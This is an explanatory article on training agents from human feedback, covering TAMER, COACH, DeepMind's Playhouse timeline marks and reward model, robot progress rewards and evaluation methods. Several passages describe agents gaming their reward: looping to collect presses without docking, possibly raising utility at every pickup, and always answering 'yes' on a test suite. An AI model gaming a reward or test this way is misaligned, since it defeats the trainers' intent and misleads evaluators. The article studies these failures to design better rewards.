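Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. Other methods that updated after every move learned more slowly and cleared fewer lines at their peak. Methods that searched over whole policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games.

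The other test was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. With 19 trainers, TAMER beat a well-tuned reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts, then the two performed about equally. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others. Live feedback seems most useful for getting an agent to a decent standard quickly.

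### Which action did the trainer mean?

A Tetris trainer has more than a second to judge each placement, but the Mountain Car agent picks a new action every 0.15 seconds. By the time the trainer has seen an action, judged it and pressed a key, the agent has taken several more. TAMER therefore assumes a probability distribution for the trainer's reaction delay and divides each press among recent actions:

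credit = F(time since the action began) − F(time since it ended)

Here F(d) is the probability that the delay is at most d seconds. Suppose an agent takes one action every 0.1 seconds, the trainer presses "good" at 1.0 seconds, and the delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The trainer must be reacting to something that happened between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. Four actions fit in that stretch, and each gets a quarter of the credit. For example, the action from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds ran between 0.5 and 0.4 seconds before the press, so it gets F(0.5) − F(0.4) = 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

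The program compares the press with the weighted average of its predictions for those four actions. If all four predictions were 0, the error is 1, and training raises each action's prediction a quarter as strongly as if that action alone had been credited. As with choices between clips, the action that prompted the feedback should stand out over many presses, because the actions around it vary.

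This averaging fails if the assumed delay is consistently wrong. Say a robot sees a child and slows down from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, then speeds up from 0.4 seconds onwards. A slow trainer approves of the slowing down but doesn't press until 1.0 seconds, so all the credit goes to speeding up. If the robot always speeds up after slowing down, more presses repeat the mistake instead of cancelling it out. Widening the range of assumed delays to 0.2 to 1.0 seconds would give slowing down only an eighth of the credit, while speeding up would get half.

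Researchers have assumed different delays. Knox and Stone used 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for Mountain Car. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which used a neural network to learn the Atari game Bowling, used a window of 0.28 to 4 seconds for one group of trainers. After seven minutes of training, the Bowling agents outscored the people who had trained them, averaged over nine trainers, so rough credit assignment can evidently be good enough for some games. But people take longer to respond when something is harder to spot, so a delay that suits an obvious crash may be too short for a slightly careless grip.

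Trainers can also give feedback too early. Knox and Stone told their Mountain Car trainers not to reward an action they expected but had not yet seen, because the program would credit the reward to whatever came before it. Some systems avoid the timing problem by pausing for feedback, though a robot that is moving or balancing can't always do this. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), a child marks each of a robot's answers as correct or incorrect before the exchange continues.

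### Reward, value or advantage

Even with perfect timing, a press has at least three plausible meanings. It could be an immediate reward, like a point in a game, which the agent should collect as often as possible. It could be a judgement of the action's long-term value, usually written Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking it. Or it could be a judgement of the action's advantage, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define as

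A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the total reward to expect if the agent behaves as it usually does. TAMER fits the long-term value reading best, since its agent simply takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

Unlike the other two, advantage changes as the agent improves. A dog might have three routes to a goal, worth 0, 5 and 10 points. The middle route has an advantage of +5 when the dog usually takes the worst route, but −5 once it has learned to take the best one. A trainer who judges by advantage would therefore praise the dog for taking the middle route early on and scold it for doing so later.

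MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people do this. They asked participants recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants first saw examples of all three and learned which kind of dog they had. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

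The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. It made two trips in its usual manner, then a third in the "alright" manner regardless of its group. The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third trip, next to the advantage from the illustration above.

| Dog's first two trips | Illustrative advantage of the "alright" route | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +5 | +9.8 | +24 |
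| Alright | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −5 | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been bad mildly praised the same step that everyone else criticised. This is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour, but it only partly fits the advantage formula. The dogs in the middle group did exactly what they had done before, so their feedback should have been close to zero. Instead, it was clearly negative, and no milder than the feedback for the formerly good dogs. People may have compared the dog with the behaviour they wanted as well as with its past, or lost patience when it repeated a mistake. Responses varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points.

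The experiment lasted only three trips, and participants knew from the start how good their dog was supposed to be. But a person training an agent that is actually learning has to notice its improvement without help.

### COACH and the robot that unlearned "stay"

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), around the advantage reading. Many reinforcement learning systems have a "critic", a network that estimates how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place. In its basic form, each piece of feedback f changes the policy's weights θ by

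Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, α is the step size, and ∇ gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore always makes an action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely.

To allow for reaction time, the program applies feedback to the action taken a fixed time earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. On a wheeled TurtleBot robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the delay was about 0.2 seconds. For an ordinary button press, the weight halved with roughly every 0.45 seconds further back in time. For a special +4 button, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at once.

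One of the researchers used COACH to train the TurtleBot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer had to build up from parts. These results are weak evidence about ordinary users, because the only trainer was an expert who knew both methods. The more informative result is that, in one case, praise made the TAMER robot behave worse.

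The robot had to stay put whenever it saw the ball, and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first rewarded staying with rapid presses, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it with a single press, and it drove forward.

Suppose, for example, that the burst had taught the model to predict +5 for staying and +3 for driving forward. A single press of +1 is below the +5 prediction, so training lowers the predicted value of staying. If that value falls below +3, the robot drives forward. The trainer meant that staying was still right, but TAMER treats the press as a rating of only +1. Under COACH, the same press makes staying more likely.

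Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original version of COACH can settle on a poor policy in tasks where later rewards should count for less. They proved that a modified version converges whether feedback represents immediate reward, advantage or agreement with a target behaviour, as long as the trainer sticks to one of these.

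### When an agent collects presses like points

Treating presses as ordinary reward can teach the wrong behaviour even when every press is sensible. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to drive to its charger, where the run ends. The trainer gives +1 for every step towards the charger and nothing for a step away. From one step out, the robot can dock and collect a last +1, or it can keep backing up and approaching again forever, collecting another +1 each time.

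Which option looks better depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent values a reward k steps later at γᵏ of its full value.

| γ | Dock now | Keep backing up and approaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 |

With γ at 0.9, the robot learns never to dock. The trainer could prevent this by giving −1 for every step away, but would have to do so reliably.

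In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues had 39 people use a slider to give feedback on single moves by virtual dogs on a small grid. The feedback from 36 of them created at least one loop of moves that a reward-seeking dog would prefer to repeat. To check this, the team also asked participants whether they thought a dog would like particular mixtures of praise and punishment, so the result does not depend only on the slider values.

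The participants also differed in what they rewarded. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto a permitted square, even in the wrong direction. Only five of those sixteen failed to mention the goal when asked what they were teaching, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain most of these cases. The same praise can therefore mean that a move was correct or only that it was allowed, depending on the trainer. TAMER and COACH would also have trouble with the second meaning, since it doesn't distinguish progress from wandering.

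Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same problem in data from real training sessions. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback overall, including eight whose Tetris agents could barely play. Knox and Stone then had agents maximise the long-term feedback predicted by models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. With γ at 1, every model produced the worst possible performance. These trainers had worked with agents that maximised only immediate feedback, so they had no reason to avoid feedback that rewarded loops. But in a new study where people trained agents with different values of γ from the start, performance again fell as γ rose.

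One remedy is to set γ to 0, as TAMER does, though the trainer then has to teach every step. Another is to let the task continue after the robot reaches the goal. If the robot in the example returns to its starting point after docking and can earn more presses, going straight to the charger earns 1 point per step, while driving back and forth earns half a point. With this change, Knox and Stone successfully trained agents at γ = 0.99 in a small maze. The agents could also learn where the goal was as well as which steps to take, which would help if something blocked the usual path. In later tests, Knox and Stone found that the loops could return when the agent had too little computing time to plan properly, as it probably would in a larger task.

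### How trainers change during a session

Trainers often give less feedback as a session goes on. Most of the Tetris trainers in the 2009 study had stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Fatigue could produce the same pattern, so a drop in presses alone doesn't prove that people judge by advantage. TAMER and COACH can both handle periods without feedback, but an agent that maximises total presses could treat them as evidence that its behaviour has become worse.

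People also adapt their feedback to how the agent learns. In the 2014 maze experiments, everyone who trained an agent with γ = 0 gave mostly positive feedback, while most people who trained one with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer of an agent with γ = 0.9 reported that the reward key had little effect and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Feedback collected with one algorithm may therefore poorly predict how people would train another.

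Changes in people's standards are harder to detect than changes in how much feedback they give. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analysed live feedback from 50 people, who each watched agents for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes in each of two searching games. They gave scores on a continuous scale from −1 to 1 instead of pressing one of two keys. Moments that were similar according to an image-recognition network often had very different scores. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding exploration early on and expecting more purposeful behaviour later. That is plausible, but their plots don't show when each score was given, so lapses of attention could explain some of the inconsistency.

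To address this, they compare scores only within five-second windows, because a person's standards are unlikely to change much in that time. Each window has ten scores, which yield 45 pairwise comparisons, and differences below 5% of the scale count as ties. They then train a reward model on these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. A second version trains a separate model for each person and combines their votes. After people stopped giving feedback, agents that continued learning from the combined model did better than agents using a model of the raw scores. In the more complex games, they also did better than agents using a reward formula written by experts. The agents also received reward from the game for completing the task, so these results don't isolate the effect of human feedback.

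In live training, each person's feedback changes what the agent does next, so two trainers never judge quite the same behaviour, which makes their agreement hard to measure. Combining models also helps with this problem, because each person's model can score the same recorded moments. The scores can then be compared, though this measures agreement between the models rather than between the people.

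Trainers can also mark replays, so their feedback doesn't influence the agent as they watch. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) had a person mark good and bad behaviour in replays of imperfect demonstrations, where a simulated robot was supposed to reach a goal by a particular route. Their program applied each mark to the preceding 0.6 seconds, then combined the marks with imitation learning. They argue that marking behaviour as bad gives the agent information that a pairwise comparison can't, because the better of two clips may still be unacceptable. The method reduced violations of the intended behaviour by up to 98%, though a program supplied the feedback for three of the four tasks. Several people could judge the same replay, but there would still be a reaction delay unless they could pause the recording and mark the exact moment.

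## Marking good and bad moments in a simulated home

For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind had raters mark the moments in recordings when something went right or wrong. The team collected more than five million marks and used them to train an agent that follows typed instructions in a simulated house. The marks make it much clearer which moment a rater meant.

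### The Playhouse

DeepMind introduced the house, called the Playhouse, in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). Each episode has a new arrangement of adjoining rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, filled with furniture, toys and household objects. Two players each control a virtual robot that can move around, pick things up and type messages. One player, the setter, gives instructions and asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers.

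The program gives the setter a general prompt, such as to ask whether something exists, to keep the requests varied. The setter explores the house and turns the prompt into a specific request, such as asking whether there is a blue duck in a room with no furniture. In the 2021 recordings of people playing both roles, a five-minute episode contained about four instructions, and each took 39 seconds on average.

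The two roles come from an earlier project, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which also explains why DeepMind did not start with human feedback. An untrained agent fails at almost everything, so nearly all the feedback is negative and doesn't help distinguish better attempts from worse ones. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person has to judge about a thousand before seeing a success. DeepMind therefore first trained the solver to imitate people, then used human feedback to improve it in 2022.

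In some of the 2022 sessions, a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint as a "co-pilot". When the agent was clearly failing, the co-pilot took over, finished the task and handed control back. These recordings show a mistake followed by its correction. Raters marked them the same way as ordinary sessions, so the takeover itself did not serve as a label.

### Why the raters marked a timeline

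The team rejected comparisons of whole episodes because two episodes can differ in their rooms, objects, instructions and conversation. Starting both from the same state of the house would help only briefly. If the agent brings the wrong toy in one episode and the right toy in the other, the setter's next message will probably differ too.

The team compared moments within a single episode, where the house, the setter and the request are the same. Raters saw the dialogue beside the recording and moved the mouse left or right to scan through time. They placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or did something "that brings them closer to completing the instruction", and a negative mark for a clear mistake or something "not relevant to the instruction".

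In the guidelines' example, the task was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each deserved a positive mark. Picking up a different object, wandering into another room or knocking things over deserved a negative one. Raters also marked each of the solver's messages in a dialogue task. If the setter asked for "the ball" and there were two, it counted as progress for the solver to ask which one.

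Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes total roughly 30,000 hours. Most episodes had only one rater, and the average was 1.2. The team could therefore cover many more situations than if several people had marked each episode, but few marks had a second opinion. The team doesn't report how often two raters marked the same moments.

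### From marks to a reward

The team calls its reward model "inter-temporal Bradley-Terry" because it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to two points in time. A network takes the images and dialogue up to a given moment and outputs a utility, U. To train it, the team takes pairs of moments from the same episode, with utility U₁ at the earlier moment and U₂ at the later one, and checks which marks lie between them.

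| Marks between the two moments | Loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | −log σ(U₂ − U₁) | Raises the later utility above the earlier one |
| Only negative | −log σ(U₁ − U₂) | Lowers the later utility below the earlier one |
| None | C × (U₂ − U₁)² | Keeps the two utilities close together |
| Both kinds | None | Ignores the pair |

C is a constant that sets how strongly the model should avoid changes where nobody placed a mark.

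Suppose the utility is 0.2 before the agent picks up the duck, 1.4 while it holds the duck, and 0.9 after it drops it. The rater marks the pickup as positive and the drop as negative. For the pickup, the utility rises by 1.2, so the model gives a probability of σ(1.2), or 77%, that the later moment is better, and the loss is 0.26. For the drop, the utility falls by 0.5, so the model gives a probability of 62% that the earlier moment is better, and the loss is 0.47. Both marks fall between the first and last moments, so training excludes that pair.

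The pairs without marks help to locate the change. If an episode has one positive mark at 60 seconds, any two moments before it should have similar utilities, and so should any two moments after it. Any moment after the mark should have a higher utility than any moment before it. The only curve that fits all three conditions well is flat, jumps near 60 seconds and is flat again. Unlike the live methods, this approach doesn't need an assumption about the rater's reaction time.

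The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

where x_t stands for everything seen and said up to step t. In the example, the agent receives +1.2 for the pickup and −0.5 for the drop. These add up to 0.7, the difference between the last utility and the first. This cancelling makes it harder for the agent to collect reward by going in circles, as the robot that kept backing away from its charger did. The protection isn't complete, because the network also takes the history into account. If raters often overlooked drops, the network could learn to raise the utility at every pickup.

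The team also tried a more direct model that predicted at every step whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none. The agent received the predicted marks as rewards of +1, −1 or 0. This worked better than imitation alone but significantly worse than the model based on pairs. The team doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the direct model has to predict the exact step of each click, even though a rater could just as well have clicked half a second later. The pair model only has to rank moments before and after the click in the right order.

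An action such as fetching a duck is good only if the setter asked for it, so the team also created false examples to train the reward model to take the setter's request into account. In about a third of cases, they swapped in an instruction from another episode or replaced the solver's words with someone else's.

### What the trained agent could do

The agent practised in replays of recorded sessions. The program rebuilt the original house and repeated the human setter's actions and messages while the agent acted freely. A recorded setter can't answer a question or react to a mistake, so the agent could not practise real conversation. The agent also kept imitating people throughout this training.

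Human setters then tested the agent live and judged each instruction as a success or a failure. The agent succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained only by imitation, and it was also faster. The paper reports this success rate as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another, so people in the solver's role succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. A version of the imitation agent more than twice the size still did worse on the team's other tests.

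The agent improved more at movement than at answering questions. In a simple test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent. The training settings may partly explain the difference, since the team gave the reward only a fifth as much influence over language as over movement.

Another comparison shows that even a perfectly accurate reward can be of little help if it covers too few requests. The team trained one agent directly on programmed success checks for six simple tests, including lifting an object, counting and naming a colour. That agent did well on the six tests but poorly when people judged its behaviour in the Standardised Test Suite, a set of 162 situations taken from real sessions. The programmed tests all used fixed wording, such as "Put object X next to Y", while real setters asked for things like a tower of tissue rolls.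 The agent trained on marks had also practised on real requests, so its advantage may come from that practice as well as from its reward.

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen, so the team also tested whether repeated rounds of marking would help. It collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent on one task, building a tower. Raters marked them, and the team trained a reward model and a new agent. Raters then marked another 66,000 episodes played by that agent, and the team trained a second agent using all the marks. Each round produced a better agent, and the second one scored higher than people did on a test made for this task. If these episodes also lasted five minutes, the two rounds took about 10,000 hours of play for a single skill.

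### Whether local marks make an agent short-sighted

The team warns that its agents may avoid an action that raters have often marked as a regression, even when that action is the only way to reach a later goal. If the shelf is full of books, for example, the agent has to take some off before it can put the duck there. A rater who follows the guidelines literally might mark this as negative, because the agent has picked up something that isn't a duck. A more thoughtful rater could scan forward, see why the agent moved the books and mark it as positive. The guidelines don't say what to do in this case.

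Suppose the rater does mark removing the books as negative, and the utility falls from 1.0 to 0.4, then rises to 1.6 when the duck is on the shelf. The total reward is +0.6, so an agent that valued all rewards equally would still clear the shelf. Such an agent would accept a negatively marked detour as long as the final utility was high enough.

The marks show that removing the books made things worse and that placing the duck made things better, but they don't show whether the detour was worthwhile overall, because training ignores every pair of moments with both marks in between. A final utility of 0.8 would fit the marks as well as 1.6, but would make the detour look worse than doing nothing. The model might still learn the right value from other episodes in which agents put ducks on empty shelves.

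The discount factor, which lowers the value of later rewards, causes a further problem. The team set it to 0.96 per step. If the 2022 agent made 3.75 decisions per second, like the 2021 agent with much the same design, a reward 4.5 seconds away would count for about half its value, and one 20 seconds away for about 5%. If the duck reaches the shelf 20 seconds after the agent removes the books, the later gain of 1.2 is worth only 0.06 at the start, too little to make up for the immediate loss of 0.6. Marks for the steps in between would give the agent some of the reward sooner.

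A known correction for this multiplies the next utility by the discount factor γ before subtracting the current one. The table compares the discounted totals for the 20-second example.

| Reward at each step | Clear the shelf and place the duck | Leave everything alone |
|---|---|---|
| U(next) − U(now) | −0.54 | 0 |
| γ × U(next) − U(now) | −0.93 | −0.96 |

Doing nothing is clearly better with the DeepMind formula, but clearing the shelf is slightly better with the correction. This is because the dip in the middle cancels out, so the total depends only on the utilities at the start and the end and on the time between them. Developers usually add a separate reward for completing the task, which gives the agent a much stronger reason to finish.

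Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, warn that progress rewards can lead a robot to value intermediate steps over the real goal, so they use a form designed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. A robot trained with their method went from almost no successes to a 95% success rate in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour. *LEAP* (2026), which trained a four-legged robot to look around as it navigates, makes a similar point about detours. Its progress reward is based on a computed distance to the goal, so the rewards for going somewhere to look and coming back add up to zero, and the robot loses only time.

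The Playhouse results don't settle how serious the problem is in practice. The agent's 89% success rate suggests that it rarely matters for ordinary requests. Imitating people probably helped, since people move books out of the way without being told. But in most of these tasks, every useful step looks like progress, even when building a tower, where each block brings the agent closer to the goal. The team did not separately test tasks that require a setback.

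### Newer ways to label progress

Robotics researchers have since developed several ways to label progress in long tasks. One of them, *SARM* (2025), uses recordings divided into subtasks. If folding a towel's first edge usually takes a tenth of the total time, completing it adds 10% to the progress score. Within each subtask, the score rises steadily with time, even while the robot fumbles.

*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels much closer to DeepMind's marks. A person looks at two moments in a recording and says whether the robot progressed, regressed or stagnated between them, which is also quicker than marking the boundaries of subtasks. A network learns to predict these labels and to recognise when the task is complete. The program then adds up the predicted changes to get a progress curve and fixes the end of the curve at 100% where the network recognises completion.

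Mao and colleagues tested this on a single task: a two-armed robot had to pull a towel from a pile, fold it and put it in a box within two minutes. The robot succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 78.5% using SARM and 62.1% using plain imitation. Some of the improvement came from a new way of using the progress scores in training. Without that change, the robot succeeded 92.3% of the time with the three-way labels. But the regression label covers any move away from the goal, and the training gives such moves little weight when the robot learns from recordings. The robot could therefore fail to learn moves that take it away from the goal temporarily but are needed to reach it.

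Adding up local changes can also go wrong over a long task. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors can accumulate and that comparisons of nearby moments can miss longer connections. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has finished six of nine steps in building a model aeroplane and then drops a screw. If the program simply subtracts from the score for every bad moment, a long struggle with the screw could cancel the credit for the wing already in place.

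Their solution is to have people mark the end of each subtask and any stretches where the robot performs poorly or loses progress. A robot halfway through the seventh subtask scores 6.5 out of 9. If it drops the screw, the score falls to 6 but no lower. In a test with 12 annotators, this labelling took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for giving numerical scores directly, and reviewers accepted more of the labels without changes.

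Cao and colleagues used the scores to decide which recorded actions a robot should imitate most. After two rounds of training, the robot completed the aeroplane in 75% of attempts and a toy car in 67%, compared with 50% and 42% when it imitated all actions equally. Each figure comes from 12 attempts, so the difference on each task is three successful attempts. The method handles accidents well, but it assumes that a finished subtask stays finished. If the robot had to take the wing off again to reach a screw, the score could not represent this properly. A developer could list "remove the wing" as a subtask so that the robot got credit for it, but would have to know in advance that the step would be needed.

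Takeovers like those in the Playhouse can provide labels without any extra marking. In *ProgressFlip*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that a robot was getting nowhere or going backwards before a person took over, and making progress afterwards. Robots trained this way made a whiskey sour (17 stages) in 76.7% of 30 attempts and cleared a table (21 stages) in 90.0%, compared with 0% and 6.7% for plain imitation. But the method treats everything from the start of the stage to the takeover as failure, including any good moves the robot made first, and deliberately counts detours as negative, so it does not correct short-sightedness.

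*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the DeepMind team's worry. It also compares moments within one run, but counts a regression only when the robot loses something it had already achieved, such as its grip on a cup. Taking books off a shelf would not count. It uses clean successful runs to set the overall scale from 0 to 1, so a completed task should score close to 1 even if the robot took a detour. It also combines the corrected formula from the table above with a reward for completing the task.

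After 30 minutes of training on real robots, this method reached 60.0% success on three insertion tasks and 90.0% on three object-moving tasks. Robots trained with only the completion reward reached 23.3% and 66.7%. In a separate comparison on four simulated tasks, judgements about moments within a run improved learning more than preferences between whole runs did. This supports DeepMind's choice to compare moments. The labels also seem fairly reproducible, since a language model and independent human annotators chose the same main category for 87.56% of 8,146 runs. That figure covers only runs that the team kept in its dataset.

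None of these experiments tests a necessary setback on its own. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) checks whether a model's score falls and recovers when a robot fails and tries again, and *RoboValue* (2026) adds failed recoveries and different valid orders for the same subtasks. A model could pass both tests and still lower a robot's score for clearing the shelf. A direct test would use pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the robot must first move an obstacle, and measure how much more often it gives up when it must.

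## Judging a household agent live or from recordings

DeepMind's most direct way to find out whether a newly trained Playhouse agent was better than the previous one was to let people use it. In a live evaluation, a person plays the setter for five minutes, gives the agent about 3.5 instructions or questions on average, and records after each one whether the agent succeeded. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reports about 2,200 of these episodes per agent. That comes to roughly 7,700 verdicts and 183 hours of play to score one agent.

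The same paper introduces a cheaper method, the Standardised Test Suite. The agent takes over partway through a replayed session, and raters later watch a recording of what it did. The two methods differ in who judges and who chooses the tasks, and the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

A live judge has the clear advantage of knowing what the request meant. In an episode from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked for "the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table. The team counted this as a success, but only the setter could say whether the keyboard was acceptable.

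### Easier requests for weaker agents

People adapt their requests to the agent in front of them. The DeepMind team found that setters gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, since there is little point in asking for a row of yellow fruit if the agent can't pick up a banana. As a result, live scores for a weaker and a stronger agent are based on instructions of different difficulty.

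Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent succeeds on 80% and 40%. The table shows how their scores change if the people setting the requests give the weak agent more of the easy ones.

| Hard requests (strong agent / weak agent) | Strong agent's score | Weak agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% / 20% | 75% | 72% |
| 50% / 0% | 75% | 80% |

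A modest shift hides most of the difference, and an extreme one reverses it. The team calls the real shift subtle but doesn't measure it, so a full reversal is probably rare. Still, the bias clearly makes weak agents look closer to strong ones than they are, so developers will tend to underestimate their progress.

The prompts given to setters keep the mix of task types steady, but difficulty still varies because a setter can choose a ball in plain view or a candle hidden in another room. Scores also varied between setters, and between sessions with the same setter. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, setters behaved much as they had with human partners and did not try to make the agent fail, so the live scores reflect cooperative use.

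### How the suite works

The suite removes the drift by giving every agent the same requests in the same situations.

1. **Scenario.** Researchers choose a moment from a recorded session between two people, such as one asking the other to touch a particular candle with a pillow. The original suite had 160 scenarios, ten in each of 16 categories. They came from a month of recordings that the agents had not trained on.
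2. **Forced context.** The program rebuilds the house and replays the session up to that moment. The agent receives what the human solver saw and read, but the program makes it repeat that person's actions. Every agent therefore arrives with the same history.
3. **Takeover point.** At a preset moment, for example when the setter gives the instruction, the agent starts choosing its own actions. It keeps control for a fixed time.
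4. **Ten continuations.** The agent's choices are partly random, so the program repeats each scenario ten times. This produces 1,600 recordings per agent.
5. **A single mark.** A rater skips through each recording and marks the first moment of success or failure. If the agent fails before it succeeds, the rater marks a failure.

The agent's score is the percentage of continuations marked as successes.

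Repeating a scenario helps separate skill from luck, because an agent that tosses a coin on a yes-or-no question will be right only about five times out of ten. Repetition doesn't catch an agent that always answers "yes", which gets ten out of ten whenever "yes" is right. An agent without vision did reasonably well on the suite's questions, presumably by learning which answers are common, but failed almost completely at following instructions. The team left a penalty for guessing to future work.

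Recordings also let the team test agents that were too slow to use live. Many of its agents ran at about half real-time speed, and the largest could not take part in live evaluation.

### Where the time saving comes from

The suite needed less than a sixth of the human time that live judging did. If each recording had one rater, most of the saving came from collecting 1,600 verdicts instead of 7,700. On that assumption, the time per verdict fell only from about 86 seconds of live play to about 69 seconds, which is a sixth of the 183 live hours spread over 1,600 recordings. The DeepMind team partly credits the saving to raters being able to skip through a recording, whereas a setter has to think of an instruction and wait for the agent, but this would explain only the shorter time per verdict.

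Fewer verdicts can be enough because all agents get the same requests, so none of the difference between their scores comes from one having easier ones. However, the suite covers only 160 requests. Ten attempts at the candle task show how reliably an agent does that task, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle the thousands of other things a person might ask for.

In practice, the change let the team evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators.

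### Does the suite rank agents as live users do?

To check the suite, the team ranked its agents by live score and then by each of the cheaper methods. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the agents in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Rank correlation with live scores |
|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |
| Scripted tasks, scored by a program | 0.64 |
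| Log probabilities | 0.46 |

Log probabilities measure how well an agent predicts what people did next in recordings. They are a poor guide to live performance because they weight every moment equally. People in the Playhouse recordings were idle 69% of the time on average, so an agent can score well by predicting that nothing happens. The task may depend on grabbing the right object, but that is only one of hundreds of predictions.

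Scripted tasks measure success directly, but a program has to define success. If the expected answer is "blue", the program may reject "cyan". For the 2021 agent, correcting the scoring rule for counting could change the score by up to 30%, even though the agent behaved the same way.

The 0.81 correlation is imprecise. The reported significance levels correspond to about 19 agents, which would put the true correlation between roughly 0.55 and 0.93. The suite's lead over scripted tasks is therefore likely but not certain. The agents also ranged from deliberately weakened versions to the team's best, and agents that differ this much are easier to rank than nearly equal ones. But live scores are themselves noisy and biased by easier requests, so even a perfect test would not correlate perfectly with them.

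The team points out that developers can choose scenarios to increase the correlation. They would then need to check the result on a new set of agents, because the suite might match live scores only for the agents used to select its scenarios.

In a later experiment, reported in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind trained one agent with replays of human setters and another with a neural network that played the setter. The two did about equally well with live users and on the original suite, but the agent trained with the artificial setter did significantly worse on a harder suite of 162 scenarios, taken from sessions in which people had tried to challenge an agent. Ordinary requests were apparently too easy to reveal the difference.

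### How reliable the raters were

The team regularly gave raters reference episodes whose right answers it already knew. The raters reached close to 90% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures they recognised.

The paper concludes that rating errors add little variance. But they do bring agents' scores closer together. If raters are right about 90% of successes and 90% of failures, an agent that really succeeds 80% of the time scores 74%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 58%, so a gap of 20 points becomes 16. The order stays the same as long as raters make mistakes equally often with both agents.

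Balanced accuracy matters because plain agreement can be very misleading here. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) reports how often individual verdicts matched the majority on recordings that several raters watched. For human players, the main text gives 87.56% for solver episodes and 91.88% for setter episodes. In setter episodes, raters judged whether the request followed the prompt and fitted what the setter had seen. The appendix reverses these two figures.

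Raters' rates of agreement with the majority make them look more accurate than they are. Human solvers succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, so someone who marked every attempt as a success without watching would match the majority about as often as the real raters did. That person's balanced accuracy would be 50%, compared with 87% to 88% for the real raters on human episodes. An agent that couldn't see succeeded only about 2% of the time. Raters matched the majority on 98% of its attempts, but their balanced accuracy was 84%, because its rare successes were no easier to recognise. Even the balanced figures somewhat overstate accuracy, as any comparison with the majority does.

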